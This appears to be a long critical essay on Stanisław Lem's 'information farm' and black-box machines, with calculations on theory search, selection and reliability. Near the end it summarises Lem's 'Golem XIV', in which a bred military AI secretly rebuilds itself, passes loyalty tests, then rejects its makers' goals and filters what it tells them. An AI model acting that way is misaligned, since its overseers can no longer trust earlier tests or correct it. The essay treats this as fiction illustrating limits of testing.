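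Lem expects machines to eventually take over the causal side of human language, while people keep the comprehending side. Science would deliver predictions without explanations, and people would use their side of language to receive the results, describe their experiences and decide what is worth having.

Lem returns to the subject at the end of the book, where he writes that the language of the chromosomes "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies". Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, credits Lem with anticipating the training of neural networks and dates the line to 1964. But Lem signed this conclusion in August 1966, in time for the expanded second edition of 1967.

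Lem's translators differ over what he claims for heredity. In Zylinska's version, its lack of intelligence is "much more productive" than our wisdom. In Konior's, which appears in *Existential Technologies*, its lack of understanding is "far more efficient". Heredity is certainly productive, but it is hard to call it efficient when, in another passage that Konior translates, Lem describes evolution burying vast numbers of victims in trials that last millions of years.

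### Not necessary, or not possible

In "The Black Box", Lem allows that the designer could perhaps find out how the box works, but says the designer will remain ignorant mainly because the knowledge "will not be necessary". In the next part, on machines that run factories, nobody knows the inner states of a black box "by definition". A few pages later, when he discusses a machine that runs a whole economy, "no one can know" its algorithm.

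Lem treats these claims as the same, but they need different support. Whether knowledge is necessary depends on what the owner wants and how easily the owner can check the results, and the answer can change from year to year. Lem recognizes this in the case of the brain. Evolution left us ignorant of how we think because the knowledge did not help us survive, and if we now need it, he says, "we must gain it ourselves". He could hardly give that advice if he thought the knowledge was unobtainable.

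Appealing to the definition of "black box" doesn't establish anything about an actual machine. If the term means a device whose insides nobody knows, then nobody knows the insides of a black box by definition, and a device stops being one as soon as somebody learns what is inside.

To show that nobody *can* know, Lem would have to identify an obstacle. He points out that the economic machine works probabilistically, so it may respond differently to the same situation, and that it learns from its mistakes. Both are reasons to doubt that anyone could predict exactly what it will do. Lem usually uses "algorithm" to mean a prescription from which one can predict every later stage. If he means that here, perhaps nobody can know the machine's algorithm because it doesn't have one. But that leaves open whether anyone can explain how the machine works.

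Suppose an engineer connects a Geiger counter to a lamp, so that the lamp flashes whenever an atom decays in a speck of radium beside it. The engineer has drawn the circuit and can explain what causes each flash, but nobody can predict when the next one will come. A process that involves no chance can also be unpredictable. Suppose we start with a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. On average, a small error in the starting value doubles at each step, so an error of one part in ten billion grows to the size of the whole range in about 33 steps. Someone who knows the rule perfectly, and the starting value to ten decimal places, can predict almost nothing about the fortieth number.

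A machine that learns is even less mysterious. It only appears to meet the same situation twice to an outside observer, because the first encounter has changed it. Lem explains this well in a note to an earlier chapter. A Martian watching traffic sees a Mr. Smith drive halfway to work and turn round, and attributes this to chance, but Mr. Smith has left his briefcase at home. The briefcase is a "hidden parameter", and Lem recommends looking for hidden parameters wherever possible. On this advice, the owners of the economic machine would look inside it before concluding that nobody could explain it.

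Size is a more serious obstacle. Lem puts the information in a mature organism, described molecule by molecule, at about 10^25 bits. Even at fifty bits a second, a generous reading speed, that would take about six million billion years to read. But an explanation need not include every bit, and Lem himself says that theories are useful because they leave most things out. A Martian who wants to know what human beings look like will learn more from a blurred photograph than from a faithful portrait of Mr. Smith, which would suggest that everyone has a bulbous nose and a bruise under the left eye. A simplified account of a black box might also be good enough, depending on what its owners wanted to know.

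Lem makes a better argument for a limit to human understanding in "Linguistic Engineering", without mentioning unpredictability. Natural selection shaped the human mind for purposes that had nothing to do with quantum theory. Lem thinks it would be very odd if the kinds of order this mind can grasp turned out to be exactly the kinds that exist. He admits that this is possible, but thinks it more prudent to assume that we have limits and look for them. This is a reasonable ground for expecting that we will never be able to explain some machines, though it doesn't let us tell in advance which ones.

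## The information farm, step by step

Lem intended the information farm, unlike these inexplicable machines, to produce scientific theories, which people would read and use even though nobody had followed the process behind them. He describes the farm in the seventh chapter of *Summa Technologiae*, after a long discussion of the nature of theories. A useful theory, he says, needs an input for the facts it generalizes and an output for the facts it predicts. A machine that makes theories must therefore collect facts, generalize from them, and check the result against new facts.

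### Why not try everything?

The simplest such machine would go through every possible theory and keep the ones that fit. Lem knew of Amarel's plan for a computer that searches for theories, and he thought any search of this kind would become impractical with just a few more variables. He says a large computer doing a million operations a second can handle five variables in two hours, but six would take 30,000 such computers several dozen years.

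Lem gives no formula and says only that the computer goes through all the values of the variables, which cannot be right as stated. In two hours the computer performs 7.2 billion operations, enough to cover every combination of five variables with about 94 values each. A sixth such variable would multiply the work by 94, and a single computer would take eight days to finish.

The figures make more sense if the computer goes through rules. Suppose each variable is a yes-or-no matter, such as whether it is raining, and a rule gives a yes-or-no answer for every combination of them. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* combinations. A rule can give either answer to each, so the number of possible rules is

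2^(2^*n*).

Three variables allow 256 rules. Five allow 4,294,967,296, which take 1.2 hours to test at one rule per operation. Six allow 18,446,744,073,709,551,616, which would take 30,000 computers 19.5 years. If testing a rule takes 1.7 operations on average, the times become two hours and 33 years, very close to Lem's figures. This is a reconstruction, and Lem may have taken his figures from someone who had another calculation in mind, but it is hard to get such a big jump from one extra variable in any other way. *Hypothesis spaces*, a teaching slide from the National University of Singapore, gives the same figure for six variables as the number of different decision trees with six yes-or-no attributes.

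Faster computers have not helped much. Cook (2020), in *How much can Boolean expressions be simplified?*, estimated that a laptop would take more than a year to simplify every five-variable rule, and that six variables would be infeasible even if the program ran a billion times faster. According to *Minimal Boolean Formulas* (2011), probably nobody knew how many uses of "and" or "or" the hardest five-variable rules need until April 2010, when its author and Alex Healy computed that they need 28.

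Many rules are variations on one another, so grouping them helps more. *Classifying Functions with Exact Synthesis* describes how to group rules that become the same after reordering the variables or swapping yes for no. This reduces the six-variable rules to about 200 trillion classes, which one of Lem's computers could go through in a little over six years. But seven variables still leave more than 10^32 classes. Lem allowed for such shortcuts, since he applied his limit only where nobody can see a connection among the variables.

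He concluded that no system, even one the size of the observable universe, could deal with more than several dozen unrelated variables. If he was counting rules, that limit is far too high. Nine variables allow about 10^154 rules, but if every atom in the observable universe had tested a million rules a second since the Big Bang, the total tested would be less than 10^104.

The solution is to ignore most variables. Lem points out that no organism regulates its individual electrons, and that none could have evolved if it had needed to. Theories are possible for a similar reason, because many phenomena have far fewer features in common than any one of them has in total. A model of the human brain can leave out Mr. Smith's meeting with his aunt yesterday, but may have to include it if she told him she was disinheriting him. A machine that reproduced every detail would be a "universal plagiarizer"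 and would discover nothing. The farm therefore has to determine which variables matter as well as how they are related.

### Eggs and grey capes

Lem's model for the farm is the fertilized egg. Anyone who wants the organism can fertilize an egg and wait, but a chemist trying to write out every reaction in its development would, Lem says, run out of room even on all the Earth's land and oceans. In the English translation there are quadrillions of formulae. At ten square centimetres apiece, a quadrillion would fit into Egypt. But Lem presumably wrote *kwadryliony*, and a Polish *kwadrylion* is 10^24, a billion times an English quadrillion. That many formulae would cover the Earth about two million times.

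He asks whether a theory could grow in the same way. "Information should develop from information, just as organisms develop from organisms," he writes, and pieces of it should cross-breed and mutate. He first uses a children's game to explain how living things gather information about their surroundings.

Each child in the first group gets a packet containing instructions and a foil cape, in some shade between very light grey and almost black. The child puts on the cape and runs down a dark grey corridor past an open window, where a marksman waits with a toy gun that fires peas. A child who isn't hit puts the cape and instructions back in the packet and hands it to someone in the next group. Pale capes stand out against the wall, so after a few rounds nearly all the remaining capes are dark grey.

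The children also learn to run fast and keep low. These skills don't go into the packet, so each group has to learn them again. The packet is the genotype, and the child in the cape, including the learned skills, is the phenotype. If a factory error produces some spotted capes, the marksman soon eliminates them. But if someone has put up spotted wallpaper, the spotted capes replace the others.

Lem describes two channels through which information circulates. In one, the packet shapes the runner, as hereditary molecules direct an organism's growth. In the other, what happens to the runner in the corridor determines whether the packet goes any further. The environment acts only on whole organisms, but what it does to them changes which molecules the next generation receives.

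The Soviet biologist Ivan Schmalhausen had argued that a grown organism contains no more information than its genotype, and that it only appears to gain some from its surroundings. Lem disagreed, and thought the dispute was very important for the farm. He had reason to worry, because a process that merely unfolded what its starting molecules contained would be like deducing theorems from axioms. But selection brings in information from outside even if no individual learns anything, just as the capes would turn dark grey without any child noticing the wall.

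### Information about something

A telegraph company charges as much for a hundred characters of gossip as for a hundred characters of Einstein's work. Its engineers care how improbable a message is among all those the sender might have chosen. Lem calls this selective information and distinguishes it from structural information, which depends on the situation the message represents.

In the translation's example, a fly's smudge changes "boron is a chemical element" to "moron is a chemical element". If we know the word is one of the hundred or so that would make the sentence true, finding out which one gives us log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If it could be any of 50,000 words, finding out gives us 15.6 bits. The smudge has therefore increased the selective information and reduced the structural information.

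Lem does not give an exact definition of structural information. The nearest thing in standard information theory is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. For a wall *W* and a cape *C* it is

*I*(*W*; *C*) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*W* | *C*),

where *H*(*W*) is our uncertainty about the wall in bits, and *H*(*W* | *C*) is what remains of it once we have seen the cape. Suppose eight schools play the game in corridors of eight different shades. Before the first run, a cape from one of the packets is no help in guessing which corridor it came from. Our uncertainty is three bits with or without it, and the mutual information is zero. If each school ends up with capes that match its wall, one look in a packet settles the matter, and the mutual information is three bits. (It would also be three bits if each wall reliably went with the wrong shade,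 so whoever opens the packet has to know the code.)

Ordinary evolution does not favour this kind of information for its own sake. A hedgehog's spines help it survive whether or not anything in it represents a fox. On the farm, Lem replaces the survival of the best adapted with a new law: "that which expresses the environment most adequately survives."

He explains what this requires with a gravel riverbed. If a series of barriers with round holes crosses the river, only round stones will get through. This is a kind of order, but the stones represent nothing outside themselves. For them to do so, someone would have to connect the barriers to a process elsewhere, so that the holes changed with that process.

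### From carriers to theories

In Lem's farm, scholars first decide what to study and which of its countless variables to consider. They make the initial observations in the usual way, and chemists translate these into molecules. Lem gives the farm this start because it might take as long as evolution did if it began from nothing.

The molecules are the carriers. Lem suggests large synthetic polymers that grow by picking up particles of "food" from the surrounding liquid. (The New Inquiry's *The Art of Conjecturing* describes them as microorganisms, but Lem's carriers are not alive.) As a carrier grows, its successive states have to correspond to the successive states of some process in the world. Lem calls such a model isodynamic. A model of an egg made of little spheres is not isodynamic, because it will never hatch even if every atom is in the right place.

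The farmers choose several trillion carriers known to start off in the right direction and put them into a container. The carriers then pass through a series of containers, each of which is a sieve. Instruments connect each sieve to the real process, and the sieve turns their readings into molecules that record the present state of the process. These molecules collide with the carriers. A carrier in the corresponding state fits one of the recording molecules, much as an antigen fits an antibody, and the pair settles out of the liquid. Only these carriers go on to the next sieve, which tests them against a later state. The carriers that get through every sieve have matched the process from beginning to end.

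At this point the farmers have a model of one phenomenon, such as the fall of one stone. In parallel, they grow models of every other phenomenon in the same class, seven hundred million of them in Lem's example. A theory has to contain what they all have in common.

The farmers therefore start a second generation of carriers, which model the first generation instead of the world. Each leaves out some variables. Those that leave out something important drift away from the development they are supposed to follow, and the sieves remove them. If the carriers that reach the end are practically identical in structure, Lem says, a theory of the class has "crystallized". If they still differ, the selection continues.

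Theories of different classes then compete in the same way to form a theory covering several classes, and the process repeats at higher levels. The farm reverses the direction of biological evolution, which began with one kind of cell and branched into millions of species. It starts with millions of separate phenomena and works towards a single "theory of everything that exists", which Lem thinks nobody will ever reach.

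The division into stages was sensible. *A Heuristic Programming Study of Theory Formation in Science* (Buchanan, Feigenbaum and Lederberg, 1971) describes a similar plan for a computer program, Meta-DENDRAL, which was to reason from data to plausible generalizations and then organize these into a unified theory.

### A farm for falling bodies

To see what the two generations do, suppose we drop a red two-kilogram ball from a tower and ignore air resistance. The carriers stand for five candidate laws, in which *d* is the distance fallen in metres, *t* the time in seconds and *m* the mass in kilograms. There is a sieve at the end of each second.

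| Candidate law | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 4.9*t* | 4.9 | 9.8 | 14.7 | fails at 2 s |
| *d* = 4.9*t*³ | 4.9 | 39.2 | 132.3 | fails at 2 s |
| *d* = 4.9 × 4^(*t*−1) | 4.9 | 19.6 | 78.4 | fails at 3 s |
| *d* = 2.45*mt*² | 4.9 | 19.6 | 44.1 | passes |
| *d* = 4.9*t*² | 4.9 | 19.6 | 44.1 | passes |
| Observed | 4.9 | 19.6 | 44.1 | |

Two laws get through. The one containing *m* is false, but no sieve can filter it out as long as the only ball weighs two kilograms. A parallel population models a blue ball that weighs one kilogram and falls exactly as fast. This population also produces 4.9*t*², along with a different false law, 4.9*mt*².

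A carrier in the second generation has to follow both balls. The law 2.45*mt*² gives half the right distance for the blue ball, and 4.9*mt*² gives twice the right distance for the red one, so both drop out. A carrier that omits time puts the ball at the same height throughout its fall and soon fails, but omitting mass or colour does no harm.

But keeping insignificant variables does no harm either. A carrier with the rule "4.9*t*² if the ball is red, and 4.9*t*² if it is blue" predicts every fall correctly and passes every sieve, although the colour makes no difference. Lem expects further rounds of selection to remove such variables, but a test of predictions alone removes only the carriers that have left out too much. To get rid of the colour, the farm would need to favour carriers with fewer variables. Perhaps smaller molecules could grow on less food, but Lem does not provide for any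 such advantage.

Suppose now that another farm has studied balls dropped on the Moon and arrived at *d* = 0.81*t*². A theory that covers both places is

*d* = ½*gt*²,

with *g* equal to 9.8 on the Earth and 1.62 on the Moon. To explain why *g* differs, the farm would need the mass and radius of each body. If the scholars had not thought of recording these at the start, no amount of sieving would supply them.

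### Selection without breeding

Lem distinguishes the farm from Ashby's intelligence amplifier, which filters random variety. The farm would start with less variety but more organization, since its carriers, like eggs, already develop in an orderly way.

Lem thinks a version of Ashby's amplifier already exists. Mathematicians invent structures that have no known use, and scientists search through these and occasionally find one that fits. For example, Arthur Cayley worked out the algebra of matrices decades before physicists needed it for quantum mechanics. Lem says that Heisenberg noticed the connection, but Heisenberg had reinvented the rule for multiplying matrices in 1925, and his colleague Max Born recognized it. Mathematicians' structures are already orderly, unlike the output of Ashby's colliding air molecules, so a search is much more likely to find one that fits.

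However, the farm is closer to Ashby's amplifier than Lem suggests, because nothing on it breeds. Lem wants pieces of information to cross-breed and mutate, but in the procedure he describes, the carriers only grow while the sieves remove most of them. Each generation's best carrier at the end is therefore one of the molecules the farmers put in at the beginning.

This is a severe limit. Four trillion is about 2^42, so choosing one carrier out of four trillion is a selection of 42 bits. Specifying one of the rules on six yes-or-no variables takes 64 bits. If each carrier embodied a different rule, chosen at random, the chance that the right one was among them would be about one in four million. The scholars would have to supply the missing 22 bits by excluding most of the wrong rules beforehand. Breeding would help, because if each survivor left many slightly altered copies, the next sieve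 would have new candidates, and small improvements could accumulate.

Chemists have since done this with real molecules. In 1990 Andrew Ellington and Jack Szostak took trillions of random RNA molecules, kept those that stuck to a particular dye, copied them, and repeated the process. They estimated that about one random molecule in ten billion could bind a dye. Their experiment makes Lem's containers look less fantastic, though the molecules only had to stick to a fixed target, not keep up with a changing one.

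Lem suggests speeding things up by letting carriers inherit acquired traits. The French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck wrongly thought that living things did this, but the designers of a farm could arrange it. In the corridor game, a child who had discovered that keeping low helped would write "keep low" on the instructions before handing over the packet. Lem also considers starting with larger "pseudo-organisms" that would record a phenomenon in full and then develop a simplified outline of it, so that a phenotype would produce its own genotype. He does not mention that carriers could also pass on useless behavior. For example, a child might escape by luck while hopping on one leg, and the next group would then receive instructions to hop.

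### Lucky carriers and missing dragons

Carriers can pass the sieves by luck, which is a problem for the whole procedure. Suppose that a carrier with no real connection to the phenomenon has a one in ten chance of matching at each sieve, independently of the others. Of *N* such carriers, about *N* × 10^(−*k*) will pass *k* sieves. With four trillion carriers and twelve sieves, about four will pass by chance. Across all seven hundred million phenomena in the class, nearly three billion will pass by chance, and it takes 22 sieves to bring that expected total below one. Lem does not say how many sieves he wants. He also does not keep back any phenomena on which to test the finished theory, although he had said that a machine for making theories should check them on new facts.

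Agreement among the survivors is not a reliable sign of truth either, because carriers built from the same polymer to the same specification may all make the same mistake. Conversely, two different molecules could embody the same theory, just as 2(*n* + 1) and 2*n* + 2 are two ways of writing the same formula, yet Lem's rule would send them back for further selection.

The biggest gap is that nobody knows what to make the carriers from, as Lem admits. He compares himself to Liao Shi Ming, who taught a pupil to fight dragons, but the pupil then couldn't find any.

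It is also unclear how the carriers could be coupled to anything. Antibodies recognize antigens by their shape, but a ball has the same shape after falling 19.6 metres as after falling 4.9. Someone would have to devise a code that turned distances into molecular surfaces, and then find polymers whose surfaces changed in the right sequence as they grew. Lem assumes part of the answer when he stocks the farm with trillions of carriers already known to begin correctly, because making those carriers would be much of the work.

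Each carrier also has to develop at the same speed as the process it represents, because the sieves compare it with the present state of that process. Neptune takes 165 years to go round the Sun, so waiting for it to complete an orbit would be impractical. The farmers could use old observations instead, but the finished carrier would still have to run faster than the planet to be useful. Lem does not explain how to speed it up without disturbing the correspondence between the two.

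### Reading the result

If all this worked, the farmers would have a theory in the form of a molecule. Lem says that it "can be coded into a language that will be understood by us", so people could read the theory even though nobody had followed the process that produced it.

The process can be opaque when the product is not, and vice versa. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a goddess revealed formulas to him in dreams. Nobody could follow that process, but other mathematicians could read the formulas and prove many of them. An apple breeder, by contrast, may have a record of every cross and still not know why the new variety resists disease.

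An opaque process matters much less if the product is readable. Anyone who gets *d* = 4.9*t*² from the farm can test it with a stopwatch, and can see which variables it uses and where it might fail, without knowing what happened in the containers. The owners of the black box that Lem wanted to put in charge of an economy could not check its decisions this way. The farm is therefore easier to defend than the black box, if its products really are readable.

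Lem's reason for thinking so is weak. He describes a simpler farm in which molecules carry out calculations or design machines, and argues that because engineers can translate numbers into molecules, they can translate the resulting structure back into numbers or plans. That may be true of a length or a temperature, but a theory is harder to translate back because it consists of relations among many parts. Biologists know which three letters of DNA correspond to which amino acid, but that doesn't enable them to work out an animal's behaviour from its genome.

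The farm's output would also conflict with Lem's reason for wanting the farm. He blames people's poor grasp of societies and the weather on how few variables they can reason about at once. A farm that overcame this limit would produce theories with hundreds of variables. Translators might put such a theory into ordinary symbols without making it any easier to understand. The farm's theories would then be hardest to understand in the subjects where people most needed them.

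Majewski sees a different problem with the farm, which he calls a kind of programmed metascience. He observes that it produces lumps of matter from which someone still has to decipher a theory. Lem had set out to merge theory with practice, but the farm delivers only instructions for building, and Majewski thinks Lem either overlooked this contradiction or deliberately ignored it. "Contradiction" seems too strong, because a chemical process can produce a theory without putting it into practice, just as a printing press can produce a cookery book without cooking. But Majewski is right that deciphering the theory is a separate task, and Lem says almost nothing about it.

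Even a theory that people had deciphered need not describe what is actually happening. Lem illustrates this with another game, in which a man playing Nature sits in a room and shows pairs of numbers at the window. He produces them with operations chosen at random from a list of fifty, some of which depend on whether his left ear itches. A scientist outside gradually finds regularities and makes rough predictions, but he will never work out an algorithm that accounts for the itching. The parts of his theory do not correspond one to one with anything in the room. A farm that selects for correct predictions could easily produce theories of this kind. Lem would not have minded, since he compared theoretical concepts to the rungs of a ladder that people climb to reach something useful in the attic.

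For some purposes Lem drops the translation. He says carriers could model the motion of three, five or six bodies attracting one another, which formal mathematics strictly speaking cannot. (The Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman had published an exact solution for three bodies in 1912, but it is an infinite series that converges far too slowly to be useful.) The farmers would let the carriers develop, then read off the positions of the bodies without extracting a law. They would need to understand the readings but not the molecule that serves as the model.

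Lem ends with carriers that build things. These "working sperm" would contain a description of an object, instructions for making it, and directions for turning local materials into the ones needed. Planted in sand, with an energy source and perhaps a few extra ingredients, one of them could produce anything that can be made from silica. At this stage the farm is again like the gardener's apple tree, because nobody would have to decipher anything.

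## Where Lem thought the method would fail

Much of Lem's very long note to this suggestion concerns what could go wrong. He had proposed the farm as a cure for the megabyte bomb, but he warns that a successful farm could itself turn into a bomb, "if not a megabyte then at least a gigabyte one". The sieves discard false theories but let true ones through, whether or not they are useful. Lem says that a "mindless" farm would as readily discover that Jupiter's clouds can be dyed golden as find a way to travel across galaxies.

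### The farm that gets too far ahead

Someone therefore has to select for importance as well as truth. Lem thinks people can do this as long as the farm works on tasks they have set, at least in outline. He pictures a pyramid in which the lowest cells collect facts, the cells above them look for relations between facts, and higher ones look for relations between relations. Only what might be useful to the civilization should come out at the top. If the farm gets too far ahead of what its owners know, they can no longer tell which results are irrelevant. They cannot translate the results either, because their language has no terms for them.

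Lem imagines a farm that opens in the early Middle Ages and supplies knowledge of atomic technology, cybernetics and radio astronomy. He says the people of the time could not take in even a small fraction of it. They would be even less able to decide whether to build nuclear weapons, or whether to develop many of the new technologies or only a few.

This argument treats three separate problems as one: failing to understand a result, being unable to use it, and not knowing whether to want it. A medieval surgeon who learned from the farm that he should boil his instruments could have saved lives without knowing about bacteria. Instructions for a laser would have been useless to him even if he had understood them, because he had no electricity. A king who understood nuclear weapons and could build them would still have had to decide whether to do so, a decision that twentieth-century governments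 also found difficult.

Lem's own account of the farm also makes the example unlikely, because scholars choose the variables at the start and instruments connect the sieves to the world. Medieval scholars could have farmed theories of the planets' motions, but they could not have connected a sieve to radio waves from the Milky Way without a radio receiver. To get that far ahead, the farm would have to build new instruments.

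The number of inventions seems a more likely problem. Lem fears "a billion 'possible inventions' that no one is going to find useful". By Ashby's measure, choosing one of a billion takes only about 30 bits, but somebody has to supply them. If a committee needs an hour to judge each invention and sits for 2,000 hours a year, it will take 500,000 years to judge them all. Ten thousand committees could finish in fifty years, but the farm would have produced many more inventions by then. A civilization that built the farm because it was running out of scientists would not have enough people to judge them.

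If the farm comes across something that might one day matter as much as television, Lem's remedy is for people to judge whether it is worth pursuing while the farm is still gathering the first information. But he had argued earlier that a civilization cannot escape the megabyte bomb by planning, because nobody can tell in advance which research will prove valuable. Majewski describes the farm as a plan to turn the growth of science from a chaotic process into a strictly determined one. The note suggests that Lem did not expect the farm to achieve this unless people kept steering it, which would require the foresight he had said they lacked.

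### A librarian who understands

Libraries already had a version of the problem. Lem complained that scientists sometimes found it cheaper to repeat an experiment than to look for the paper that reported it. He warned that unless methods improved within fifty years, books would cover the world and everyone would work as a librarian. He wanted a discipline to guide people through what they already knew, and called it "ariadnology" after Ariadne, whose thread led Theseus out of the labyrinth.

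Lem had no faith in mechanical methods such as counting how often experts cite a work or selecting works that use certain terms frequently. He thought a machine librarian would have to understand what it sent to people. But a machine that understood all of science would be a better specialist than all the researchers put together, which Lem calls a paradox. It is also a problem for his information farm, because he wanted to get information out of Nature without going through any brain, and sorting the output would require a very good one.

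Lem was too pessimistic about counting. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page described Google, a search engine that ranked a web page by the links pointing to it and gave more weight to links from highly ranked pages. It worked very well without understanding anything. But most links were made by people who had looked at the page and thought it worth mentioning, so the program could use their judgements. Nobody would have read the farm's billion inventions when they arrived, so there would be no judgements to count.

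### What can be done and what should be done

Lem writes that the farm "reveals what can be achieved but not whether we should proceed at all". It might, for example, show how to rebuild people so that they are almost indestructible. Hardly anyone would die, so people would have to stop having children or the world would fill up. Each course would offer a great deal but rule out the other. Familiar criteria may also no longer apply, since a civilization with an inexhaustible source of energy has no reason to prefer the process that saves energy. Lem grants that an electronic ruler could make such decisions but finds that unacceptable "for nonphysical reasons".

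Lem draws this division a little too sharply. Many disagreements about what to do are really disagreements about what will happen, and the farm could help with those. It might predict how soon the world would fill up, or whether people who live for ten thousand years would go mad with boredom. Even with all the predictions, someone would still have to weigh the interests of people already alive against those of children who would never be born.

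Lem's gardener never faced this difficulty. He could ignore how the tree makes apples because he knew he wanted apples and could tell a good one by tasting it. The owner of a farm that produces unheard-of things has to find out what they are for, which requires understanding, though not of how the farm works.

### A lampoon of evolution

In the next chapter, "A Lampoon of Evolution", Lem reviews evolution's work as if evolution were an engineer with a poor record. Evolution was his model for the farm and his main proof that complex things can arise without a plan, so its faults suggest how the farm might fail. Majewski attributes Lem's hostility to the blind randomness of the process. Randomness is one of Lem's complaints, but several others concern selection, which keeps only what is immediately useful.

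For example, Lem suggests that the heart would do better as an electromagnetic pump driving magnetic blood cells. The flow would be steadier, and the heart would not squeeze its own blood vessels shut at each beat. But magnetic blood would be useless without the new heart, which could not pump ordinary blood. If each change appeared in one birth in a million and died out at once without the other, both would appear together in one birth in a trillion. In reality each would need many mutations, so the odds are far worse, whereas an engineer can design both changes together.

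A later discovery undermined his other example, the wheel. Lem says evolution could not produce one because even the smallest wheel has to be complete before it is useful. In 1974 Michael Silverman and Melvin Simon showed that bacteria swim by rotating their flagella, and each flagellum has a motor with a shaft and a bearing. The parts presumably did other jobs before they formed a motor. The example is a reason not to declare any particular design out of evolution's reach, though it does not show that evolution can reach them all.

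Evolution also cannot abandon an old solution, because a species has to stay alive while it changes. A rocket designer, by contrast, will drop chemical fuel as soon as a nuclear engine works. Lem says predatory reptiles kept a mechanically primitive jaw for tens of millions of years. A human embryo still forms arches like those that become gills in a fish, and then turns them into parts of the jaw and throat. Lem thinks each needless complication is another way for growth to go wrong. He admits that criticizing organs nobody fully understands may be a "lampoon of ignorance", but he thinks the way evolution works explains much of their complexity.

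The owners of an information farm could at least throw everything out and start again, but they would still lose any theory that begins badly and improves later. When Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543, his predictions were no better overall than those of the old system, and they still relied on many small circles. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses in 1609 and made the predictions much more accurate. A sieve that tested only accuracy would not have favoured Copernicus's theory during those 66 years. Astronomers who kept it did so partly because it made better sense of the order of the planets, which they could see only by understanding the theory.

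### Unreliable parts

Lem's remaining complaint concerns errors. In a machine of 500 parts that needs every one of them, parts that are each 99 percent reliable give a reliability of

0.99^500 ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1 percent. (Lem rounds it up to 1.) Suppose the designer doubles every part, so that either member of a pair can do the job. A pair then fails only once in 10,000 times, and the reliability of the whole becomes

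0.9999^500 ≈ 0.95.

Living things use doubling too, along with constant repair. The calculation assumes that the two members of a pair fail independently, but a fire would destroy both. Lem adds that safeguards eventually become a burden, just as a long enough steel cable breaks under its own weight however thick it is.

Evolution's other safeguard is to produce a population and let many of its members fail. Lem's example is again the "working sperm" that would build a machine out of the ground of another planet, where a copying error could make the machine useless. Following evolution would mean growing "a forest of developing machines" and picking the best, and he says no engineer could accept that. In a note he concedes that this "antistatistical" attitude is already out of date, because engineers use statistics to manage the reliability of mass-produced devices.

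Whether the method is acceptable depends largely on what happens to the rejects. Nobody minds losing trillions of molecules in a container, but Lem also considers programming knowledge into human heredity, so that children would be born experts in quantum mechanics. He fears the extra complexity would cause more copying errors and produce disabled children instead. Later he complains that 250,000 children a year are born with serious defects because evolution works as long as most come out well.

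### Harm that comes after the test

Selection also cannot correct harm that appears only after an animal has reproduced. According to Lem, the tusks of old mammoths grew until they crossed, and the animals slowly starved, but by then they had already had their offspring. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane had used the same reasoning to explain death in general, attributing it to genes that do harm only late in life. Lem found this explanation hard to accept, although his mammoths illustrate it well.

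Lem describes a similar weakness in a regulator, using an example from the Soviet cyberneticist Alexey Ivakhnenko. A computer rides on a wheeled "tortoise" that has no senses, only a device that measures how well the computer is working. When heat or vibration makes the computer work worse, the tortoise wanders until it works better. The designer doesn't have to foresee every danger, because the tortoise will also leave a place where a magnetic field disturbs the computer. But Lem says the method fails when the harm is delayed, as with radioactivity. If the tortoise moves once a minute and radiation takes a week to affect the computer, the tortoise will have visited about 10,000 places by then, with no way of telling which one did the damage. Lem similarly warns that the black box that would run an economy cannot report harm to anything it does not represent.

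People have made the tortoise's mistake. In the 1910s and 1920s, American factories taught the women who painted watch dials with luminous radium paint to point their brushes with their lips. The dials glowed as they should, but years later some of the painters' jawbones decayed. Radium is chemically similar to calcium, which the body stores in bone, so a chemist had reason to worry long before any harm was visible.

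Lem could reply that a decayed jawbone is also a result, and that someone who counts all the results, however late, needs nothing else to judge a machine. That is right in principle, but people have to decide whether to use a machine before all the results are in. Until then, knowing how it works is often the best evidence of what the results will be.

### Lymphater and Golem

Lem had written about a maker's regrets before he wrote about the farm. In "Lymphater's Formula" (1961), available in English in *The Truth and Other Stories*, which SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* dates to 2021, the mathematician Ammon Lymphater studies ants and wonders why evolution has made so little use of inherited knowledge. He builds a being, known only as "It", that instantly knows everything within a range that keeps growing. It tells him that evolution could not produce It directly and made human beings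 as a tool for the purpose. Lymphater destroys It, but It is not worried, because sooner or later somebody else will build another. On this view, evolution can reach a design that small useful steps would not lead to if it produces engineers first. The story also complicates the question of whether to proceed, since one maker's refusal achieves very little if others can make the same thing.

In *Imaginary Magnitude*, Lem gave a longer history of a machine that outgrows its makers. He published the first part in 1973 and the complete *Golem XIV* in 1981. In an imaginary foreword, a scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology explains that people built every generation of computers until about 2000, when a new method, the "invisible evolution of reason", replaced construction. A federal computer network bred new machines at night, when it was mostly idle. The machines existed only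 as patterns of symbols until someone thought them worth building in metal. Sixty-five generations took barely ten years, or about eight weeks each.

The Pentagon wanted this process to produce a strategist, and its experts built obedience into the machines as evolution builds in urges. Early on, Golem VI beat an imaginary enemy commanded by the best graduates of West Point, and another machine passed every test of its moral stability. Golem XIV then announced that it had no interest in the supremacy of the Pentagon's military doctrine. According to the foreword, the United States had spent 276 billion dollars on "a set of luminal philosophers" (the machines compute with light).

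The story is not evidence of what real machines will do, but it contains a good argument about tests. The experts had tested whether the machines could plan a war and whether they were loyal at the time, but not whether a machine would stay loyal as it became more intelligent. Professor Patch, a fictional character, had warned of an "axiological threshold" beyond which a machine might question every value they had instilled in it. Golem had also been rebuilding itself without telling anyone, and when a machine alters itself after a test, the result applies only to the earlier version.

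Golem's scientists also face the translation problem from Lem's note. They cannot publish most of what Golem says, because it would either make no sense to anyone living or require specialist knowledge. Golem therefore chooses what its listeners can follow and puts it into parables. The medieval farm could not do this, but Golem's listeners cannot check what it has left out.

In its first lecture, Golem distinguishes intelligence that evolution forms over a billion years from a designed intelligence that "has to be raised at one go". This fits poorly with the 65 generations bred in the network. An imaginary Pentagon spokesman comes closer to reconciling the two when he says the builders knew they could make only an embryo, which would have to develop by its own efforts. He says that building a greater intellect directly would be like Baron Münchhausen pulling himself out of a swamp by his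 hair. Lem had used much the same image in *Summa Technologiae*.

### Did Lem change his mind?

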